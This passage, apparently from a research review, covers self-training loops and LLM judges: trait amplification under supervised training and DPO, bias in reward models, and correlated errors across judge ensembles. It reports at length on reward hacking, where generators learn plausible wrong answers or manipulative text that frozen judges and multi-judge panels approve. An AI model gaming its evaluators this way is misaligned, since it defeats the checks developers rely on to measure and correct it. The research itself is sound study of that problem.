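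Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat settings that had shown amplification. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seed model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it. The second result probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because retrained seed models often failed to acquire the trait. Results also varied by trait. With the same seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, and faith in luck in none of 20.

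Another set of experiments used free-form documents to imitate the spread of machine-written text on the web. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each cycle used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50.

In the document experiments, each cycle again restarted from the original model. The researchers also kept training one model on its own documents and found no amplification there either, so continuing from the last model is not enough to make a trait grow. This makes sense for imitation, because a model's predictions already match its own text on average, so training on that text doesn't consistently push it in any direction.

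When traits grew under supervised training, the text usually got much worse. One model scored close to the maximum for faith in luck, but its answers were mostly lucky emojis. A developer would quickly notice this kind of failure.

### Preference pairs, with and without a restart

Traits grew much more reliably under DPO. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original model. When training continued from the latest model, the mystical tone and faith in luck grew across many settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and harmful advice only slightly. Faith in luck also grew when the rejected answers came from a more recent model instead of the original.

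When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait's growth mostly disappeared, even though the chosen answers still came from the latest model. Roe and colleagues found one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with many pairs per cycle. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

The bias equation given earlier shows why the starting point matters. Here the bias is how far the trait exceeds its level in the original model, $a$ is the share of that bias that one cycle of pairs adds, and the fixed term $s$ is zero. The anchor $m$ is 0 if training continues and 1 if it restarts. With $a = 0.5$, a bias of 10 points grows to about 51 points after four cycles of continued training, but falls below 1 point with restarts. With restarts, the bias grows only if $a$ is above 1. More pairs and a higher learning rate both increase $a$, which may explain the exception.

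Restarting also changed the reference model in these experiments, because DPO always used the model at the start of the cycle as its reference. The results therefore can't separate the effect of resetting the weights from that of resetting the reference. Resetting the reference may matter too, since errors can accumulate when the reference model changes every round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also notes this risk for noisy preferences.

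Coherence fell less when bias grew under DPO than when it grew under supervised training. GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, though sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle and the answers grew repetitive. A developer who tracked only coherence scores could miss the change.

This training used no judge and always marked the latest model's answer as chosen, to imitate users who keep preferring the newest model. The experiment shows what happens when the labels favour a trait in every cycle, but not whether a judge would produce such labels. In a self-rewarding loop, both answers in a pair come from the same generator, so they usually differ less in any one trait. A judge with no preference about the trait would choose the answer that shows more of it about half the time, so the labels would not make the trait grow. If the judge shared the generator's preference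 for the trait, it would choose that answer more often, and this experiment suggests that the trait would then build up if training continued from the last model.

The scale was also small. The DPO runs used a model with 4 billion parameters and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per cycle.

### A bias that the model already had

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that bias also grew under supervised training, even with restarts. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on short professional biographies, first on human-written ones and then on five rounds of its own. Depending on the run, the model either completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens or wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

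The main bias measure compares how accurately the model identifies men's and women's professions from their biographies. For each of 28 professions, it takes the difference between the shares of men's and women's biographies classified correctly, then averages the squared differences across professions. Higher values mean more bias.

| Start of each round | Text | Before self-training | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
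|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Completed biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Continued | New biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Restarted | Completed biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Restarted | New biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarts made the growth in bias weaker and less steady. The completed biographies support this, since with restarts the bias barely changed after the first round, but without them it kept rising. The new biographies don't support it, because the restarted model ended up more biased than the continued one, whose bias fell almost to its starting level.

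The continued model was losing its abilities generally, so that fall isn't good news. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, dropped from 42% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The gap also moved up and down by several points between rounds, so small differences in the table mean little.

These results may differ from those of Roe and colleagues because the biases had different origins. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked, so each restart removed the trait from the weights and only the text could bring it back. The gender gap was already 10.3 before any training on biographies, so a restart restores it. This explanation would fit the theory of Ren and colleagues, which concerns the biases a model starts with.

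Restarts can't fully remove an error that the generator and judge both learned in pretraining. Restarting the generator removes whatever the loop has added to the error but leaves the original error in place.

### Fresh labels in every round

Labels from an outside source can correct a judge, but restarting the generator cannot. Wolf and colleagues tested such labels over four rounds of RLHF, training a generator with 410 million parameters against a reward model with 70 million. In each round, the generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, and a new small reward model learned from the labels. The large model substituted for human labellers, and its scores defined true quality. The researchers ran most settings with eight random seeds.

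In the first round, the generator eventually learned to exploit its judge. As it moved away from its starting point, its true score rose, then fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, generators that restarted each time kept positive true scores even at that distance. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores also narrowed from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

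Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which meant 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000, gave the best results. The advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, still prevented the collapse seen in the first round but gave lower scores.

Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With small reward models, averaging the scores or the weights worked about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With larger models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data.

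Recovery depended most on where the generator started each round. A generator that continued from the previous round's model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. An otherwise identical generator that restarted from the original fine-tuned model improved in every round. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to a loss of variety in the generator's answers. A better judge can't reward good answers that the generator no longer writes. Restarting avoids this loss but discards useful learning from earlier rounds.

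Continued training was therefore risky both when the labels always favoured the latest model, as in Roe and colleagues' study, and when they came from an outside source, as in Wolf and colleagues' study. Fresh labels did not make up for a generator that had already gone wrong.

### Do the labels reach the judge's mistakes?

Fresh labels correct a judge only where they cover answers that it overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a case in which these answers are rare at first. Suppose the judge overrates 1% of a generator's answers, all of them bad and spread evenly over 50 types, and each label corrects the judge only on the type it covers. Labelling 1,000 random answers would miss about 41 of the 50 types. If training then makes the answers that the judge still overrates 1,000 times more likely relative to good ones, the missed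 types will make up about 89% of the output.

Another 1,000 labels, this time on the trained generator's answers, would almost certainly reach all 41. This plausibly explains why the judge improved over the rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, since each round's training brought the judge's mistakes into the next batch of labels. But repeating the cycle is expensive because every round needs new labels and a new training run.

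Dandapanthula and colleagues propose finding such mistakes before the final training run. Their method picks answers for labelling mainly from a generator already optimised against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on its less likely answers. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, labels chosen this way reduced how much the generator exploited the judge's mistakes, while labels on the original generator's answers did not.

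The labels themselves can also be biased. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a model that repeatedly trains on its own output after an outside verifier has removed what it judges to be wrong. They prove, for linear regression, that the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the result.

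A biased outside verifier can improve a poor model but harm a good one. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. If training moves a model from 14 to 11, its error falls from 4 to 1, but if the model starts at 10.5, its error grows from 0.5 to 1. Yi and colleagues expect early gains to level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased, and report that their experiments with image and language models match this prediction.

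Wolf and colleagues could not have detected this problem with their setup, because the same model supplied the labels and defined the true score. If that model overrated long answers, a generator that learned to write needlessly long ones would have appeared to improve.

### Training with an exact checker

Exact automated checks remove the problem of biased labels. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used them with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and wrote a short program to reproduce it. An interpreter ran the program on those examples and on others the model had not seen. Only programs that passed became training data for the next round, so no judge could approve a convincing mistake.

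The main measure was the share of 200 tasks that the model solved at least once in eight tries. Averaged over four training runs, this share rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 points on harder ones. The gains slowed as fewer solvable tasks remained, and the score did not collapse. With more tries, however, the trained model did worse than the starting model:

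| Model | Easy tasks, 8 tries | Easy tasks, 64 tries | Hard tasks, 8 tries | Hard tasks, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

These figures come from one training run, but the starting model also beat the trained model at 64 tries in the other three. Training made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but worse at finding some of the rarer ones. Tan and colleagues saw a similar loss with majority voting, where half-right labels could have caused it. Here, the labels were essentially correct, so the narrowing came from training on the solutions the model already found most often.

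Strozzi ran only two rounds, and the model learned by imitating successful programs, without preference pairs. The experiment shows that a loop can avoid rewarding errors and still lose variety. That loss matters later if the loop keeps training the same generator, because the judge can only choose among the answers the generator still writes.

### Room for error

An accurate generator limits inflation, as in Zhou's experiments, because it gives the judge few wrong answers to approve. But if the developer moves on to harder problems as the model improves, the generator can keep making mistakes. Accuracy also doesn't limit changes in style, since a generator can answer every question correctly and still write longer answers each round if the judge prefers them.

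## Do separate reward models make different mistakes?

A developer who doesn't want a model to judge itself can train a separate reward model, or train several and combine their scores. Even though separate models don't share parameters, they can still give high scores to the same wrong answers, for example because they started from the same pretrained model or learned from the same preference pairs. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members err on different answers.

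### What averaging removes

Suppose $K$ judges score the same answers. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error $\bar e$ combines $K$ terms for the individual judges with $K(K-1)$ terms for the pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{K^2}\big[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

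Adding judges shrinks the second term in the last bracket but does not change $\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$, and no number of judges reduces it below $0.5\sigma^2$. The table gives the variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

| Correlation | 1 judge | 5 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
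| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also express this as an effective number of judges:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel is worth only two.

Correlated errors limit real panels about this much. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If every pair had the cross-family correlation, the panel would still be equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about two.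 The 21-configuration panel still beat each of its members, but the nine-judge panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any dataset.

The same variance affects how fast a training loop accumulates error. By the earlier formula, if the judge's error is unrelated to quality, the average error grows by $\mathrm{Var}(e)/\lambda$ in one round. Replacing one judge with the average of five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 slows this growth by 40%, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never slow it by more than half. In the earlier example, error made up a fifth of the increase in score. These five judges would reduce that share to 13%, while five independent judges would reduce it to 5%.

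Choosing among more answers can cancel the benefit of an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that when an ensemble picks the best of $N$ answers, the error in the winner's score averages at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$, apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. If the errors follow a bell curve, $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error. When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited ensemble halves $v$, but squaring the number of answers doubles $\ln N$. The bound is therefore the same for the unlimited ensemble choosing among 256 answers as for one judge choosing among 16.

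Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If each judge's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u_j$ of its own, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part is missing from the second formula. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all three may overrate it by two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish such cases.

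They also tested ensembles on school maths problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and five judges scored them. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of questions, although at least one of the 32 was correct on 36.7%. This was 2.8 percentage points better than single judges, and the average also overrated its picks less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, did not reliably pick more correct answers than the plain average. The model solved only 3% of problems in a single attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger generators.

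*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for ensembles of unbiased judges. A generator trained on the average score of $n$ judges approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward as $n$ grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the paper warns that judges often come from the same base model, and that averaging can't remove the mistakes they share as a result.

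### Several verdicts from one judge

Using the same judge repeatedly takes fewer resources than building a panel. Yuan and colleagues averaged three grades for each answer in their self-rewarding loop, and Wu and colleagues had the model grade each answer eleven times. The variance formula also applies to repeated grades, with the grades in place of the judges. Averaging reduces the part of the error that changes between attempts. But if the judge is biased toward long answers, all eleven grades of a long answer will be too high.

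Errors can also be correlated across answers. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the generator writes several answers to a prompt, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Averaging over the group should dampen the effect of individual mistakes if they are independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) tested whether they are, using 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The judges were simple programs that compared each final answer with the correct one and sometimes failed to recognise an equivalent form.

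The correlation between errors on answers to the same prompt was 0.53. By the formula above, eight answers carry as much information as $8/(1+7\times0.53)$, or about 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, about 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. If a checker can't parse a certain way of writing square roots, it may reject all eight answers for the same reason.

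Some of the correlation may come from differences between prompts. Suppose a checker's errors are independent within each prompt, but it errs on 10% of answers to half the prompts and on 50% of answers to the other half. Pooling all the prompts then gives a correlation of 0.19. Xin did not separate this effect from the effect of answer format.

If the checker wrongly rejects all eight answers, they all get the same reward, so the generator learns no preference among them and the data is wasted. If the checker rejects only some of the right answers, training teaches the generator a wrong preference for the format the checker can read. Adding similar checkers to the panel does not make the eight answers more independent.

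### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment on correlated errors in reward models, reported in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering requests helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

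On ordinary test data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. The largest ones picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Differences appeared when a reward model chose the best of many answers. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen answer higher than models from different runs did. Two models from different runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. When the researchers trained a generator against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of the generator's answers diverged further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

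This suggests that models from one pretraining run make many of the same mistakes, even when they are fine-tuned separately. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. One combined models from different pretraining runs, and the other combined models that differed only in fine-tuning. On TL;DR, they used each to pick the best of several summaries and measured how often the pick beat one from the starting model:

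| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The larger reward model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles still beat single models when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. But PaLM 2's judgments also showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the generator worse.

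Even the ensemble with different pretraining seeds did not stop several habits from spreading. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data. After reinforcement learning, they appeared in about half of the answers from generators trained against three of the ensemble's members, and from the generator trained against the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

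Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the generator's answers moving away from the preference data. Near that data, the reward models give different scores when they are uncertain. Further away, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores agree even though none was trained on similar answers. Different pretraining seeds don't prevent this, since all the models had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data.

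### What a reward model inherits

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that some biases are already in the base model before any preference training. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference.

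The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing it further took about 100,000 comparisons, but a gap still remained between Qwen-based models and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another developer's models, which were trained with a method that preserves more of the base model.

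These tests mostly covered one-word answers and one kind of value, so they don't show how much the biases affect ordinary training. But they suggest that a reward model built from the generator's base model will start with some of the generator's preferences. Developers often build reward models this way, as Rafailov and colleagues noted. Using a different base model changes the biases, and the members of an ensemble need different biases for their errors to cancel out.

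### Judges from different families

Judges from different model families vary more than judges that differ only in seed, but Zhou found that they can still fail together. In the loop described earlier, a Qwen3 model was trained on its own verdicts about maths answers, with its reasoning suppressed. Zhou then had judges from other families grade the model's answers from before and after training. In the last row, an answer counts as approved only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all approve it. Discrimination is the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved.

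| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| All three families | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The 55% in the last row comes from the run with the mildest failure, and the average over three runs was 65%. The Llama judge's false-positive rate rose least, but the judge also approved fewer right answers after training, so it became almost as bad as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

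Correlation between the judges explains only part of the ensemble's failure. Before training, all three judges approved 44% of wrong answers; if their errors had been independent, they would have approved 24%. After training, they approved 55%, compared with 47% if their errors had been independent. The rest of the failure after training was mostly due to each judge approving so many wrong answers that all three would often have approved the same one even if their errors had been independent.

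Using the ensemble's unanimous verdict as the reward did not help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share approved by a Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in training rose from 56% to 85%. Having to satisfy three judges seems to have led the generator to more generally convincing mistakes. In another test, training the Qwen generator against only the Llama judge, which is from another model family, reduced the problem but did not solve it. Approval still exceeded accuracy by 40 points after training, compared with 61 when the generator judged itself on the same questions.

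Requiring three judges to agree was more useful on programming problems, before any training. The judges unanimously approved 16% of the wrong programs, while the strictest judge on its own approved 26%. If their errors had been independent, they would have unanimously approved 7%. Two of the three judges came from the same model family.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried averaging the judges instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on school maths, with the probability that a judge would call the answer correct as the reward. When the model was its own judge, accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when they trained it with the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. They then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM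 and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually fell in the same way, because the generator had learned stock phrases of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

Accuracy may have risen at first because this generator could already learn to solve the problems, whereas Zhou's generator had its reasoning suppressed. Tan and colleagues' ensemble also reduced noise and over-reward, so averaging can delay a failure or make it milder.

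### When no voting rule can help

Zhou also proves that, under certain conditions, no reasonable way of combining verdicts solves the problem. The proof assumes that every judge responds to one shared signal $s$, which represents how plausible an answer looks. Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. The judges' verdicts are independent given $s$.

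The combining rule can be unanimity, majority vote or any other monotone rule, meaning that an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection. It must also accept an answer that every judge approves. To see what happens when a wrong answer becomes more plausible, imagine that each judge draws a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and accepts if $U_i \le q_i(s)$. Raising $s$ while keeping the same draws can add approvals but never remove one. A monotone rule can therefore only switch from rejecting to accepting. If $h(s)$ is the probability that the whole ensemble accepts, then $h$ never falls as $s$ rises, and

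$$h(s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that all the judges accept. With three judges who each accept with probability 60%, it is 22%. If training makes the wrong answers plausible enough that each judge accepts with probability 95%, it rises to 86%, and no monotone rule can accept them less often than that.

The result depends on the judges sharing a single signal. A judge that recalculates the answer may reject a mistake no matter how plausible it looks, and the proof does not cover an ensemble that includes such a judge. The proof also does not show that a generator will find highly plausible mistakes during training, though this happened in Zhou's experiments.

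Other evidence suggests that judges don't always share one signal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 generators against frozen judges, then tested a small Llama judge on the wrong answers those judges had accepted. Answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges also partly fooled the Llama judge. Answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, which in one case accepted them less readily than the generator's original wrong answers. If the judges shared a single signal, answers that had become more plausible to the Qwen judge could not have become less plausible to the Llama judge. Some of a weak judge's mistakes may therefore be specific to it, and an ensemble can catch those.

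### Do different kinds of judge help?

The judges above were all language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared such judges with decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts without writing out any reasoning. They tested two decision models, the commercial model Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Every model judged 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human ratings, covering essays, dialogue, chemistry answers and health advice.

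For each decision model, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong verdict. The language models did so 96.0% of the time for Jev's errors and 86.5% for the Decider's. To estimate the chance rate, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that same wrong verdict on other items with the same question and human rating. The rate was about 50% for Jev and 48% for the Decider, so a common tendency to grade harshly can't explain the overlap.

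Disagreement among the human raters might explain some of it. Where several people had rated an item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. One exception was essays by language learners, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than chance would predict.

Combining decision models with language models improved accuracy only slightly. Taking the median verdict never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. Letting a decision model handle the items it was confident about and passing the rest to a fast language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test items. At least one decision model, the Decider, differs from the language models less than its output suggests, because it is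 a fine-tuned version of Qwen. None of these experiments involved training a generator.

### What a frozen judge still allows

A frozen judge doesn't drift, but the generator can still find its mistakes. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, freezing the judge prevented the large loss that occurred when the judge changed with the generator, but training against the frozen judge brought no improvement. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen copy of the generator and one that changed during training.

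Wang's study is the most systematic test of frozen judges. It paired two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges from several families, making 12 pairs in all. The generators trained on school maths for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. The judges saw no correct answers and replied yes or no without reasoning first. These are the results for the smaller generator, which answered 33% of test questions correctly before training:

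| Frozen judge | Judge quality (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
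| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. Average test accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs, although the judge's approval rate rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. Even the best judge came to accept far more wrong answers, including one that was correct until it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

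Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang checked four of these pairs after 50 steps and found that the rise came mostly from sharpening, since the generators' most likely answers were hardly more accurate than before.

Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward to test whether the judges had caused these results. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had kept it from improving. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The short training run may therefore explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the better judges, though it doesn't explain the steep falls under the weaker ones.

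Generators exploited better judges less. Wang measured how much of the remaining room for false acceptances each generator exploited, and this had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC. Within each family, generators exploited the larger judge less. Size mattered less across families, since generators exploited the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters much less than the OLMo judge of the same size.

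The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is too narrow because many of the pairs share a generator or a judge. Each pair had only two to four runs. The data also can't rule out that the gap in ability between judge and generator matters more than the quality of the judge itself. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did.

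A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not always predict what happens when the judge is used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned from the larger model's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. After this training, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on a fixed test.

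When generators were trained against the non-reasoning judges, the training reward kept rising while the score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, so the larger model did not share the errors being exploited. Generators trained against the reasoning judges also raised their gpt-oss-120b scores, but largely with manipulative answers that it overrated. One of these generators, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. The judge used in training was a small Qwen model, yet two much larger models from another developer also overrated the answers that exploited it.

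## Can an unbiased judge still amplify a generator's bias?

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can amplify a generator's habit if the answers that show the habit tend to be better. Suppose half of a generator's answers open with a short summary. Of those, 70% are good, compared with 50% of the rest. The judge accepts every good answer, rejects every bad one and ignores the summaries. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 35 with a summary and 25 without. If the generator learns to imitate the accepted answers, the share with a summary rises from 50% to 35/60, or about 58%.

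If the two success rates stay the same, every round multiplies the odds of a summary by their ratio. With $p_t$ as the share of answers with the habit, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ as the shares of good answers with and without it,

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{g_1}{g_0}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

| Round | Answers with a summary | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 62% |
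| 3 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% |

A second perfect judge would accept the same answers, so independent errors don't prevent amplification here. The judge's error is zero in the covariance formula given earlier, but the habit still covaries with quality.

If answers with and without a summary are equally good, the ratio is 1 and the share stays at 50%. Growth also slows if training narrows the gap. With success rates of 90% and 86%, one round would raise the odds by only 5%.

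*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a bias grew even when outside reward models selected the answers and preferred those without the bias. The paper leaves open whether this happens in ordinary training.

### Style changes under an exact checker

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed habits growing when only correct final answers were rewarded. They pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of maths datasets, each with a recognisable format, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. One 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in that of TinyGSM. Within one pass over the problems, it had switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format.

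In most runs, the model converged on the format in which it was initially most accurate, as the formula predicts. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on that dataset's format, although its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate at first. It ended up less accurate than the model pretrained on the original amount. The formula always predicts that the more accurate format will win, so it leaves out something that matters in real training.

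Some of the changes had nothing to do with accuracy. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM had used both single and double quotation marks around its code comments, but settled on one kind during training. In another run with a KL penalty ten times stronger, the model kept some answers in a second format and reached about the same accuracy.

A habit can also become more common because it suits more of the training problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that knew several reasoning styles on mixtures of evaluation and inversion problems. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the mixture, the share of "forward-style" reasoning ended up close to the same percentage, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The models had learned which style suited which problem, so how often they used a style overall depended on how many problems suited it.

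### How a reward model learns the habit

A preference pair records which answer won but not why. Suppose the perfect judge compares an answer that has a summary with one that doesn't, using the success rates above. Only the answer with a summary is good in 35% of pairs, and only the one without is good in 15%. In the other half, both are good or both are bad, and the judge picks at random. The answer with a summary therefore wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry model.

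A reward model that always recognised good answers would not need the summary to predict the verdicts. A real reward model recognises them imperfectly, so it also uses the summary as a clue and gives answers a higher score for having one. It then overrates bad answers that have a summary, which the original judge never did. Several reward models trained on the same pairs may all learn this mistake.

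*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such preferences differ from people's. It studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models then compared each pair of versions.

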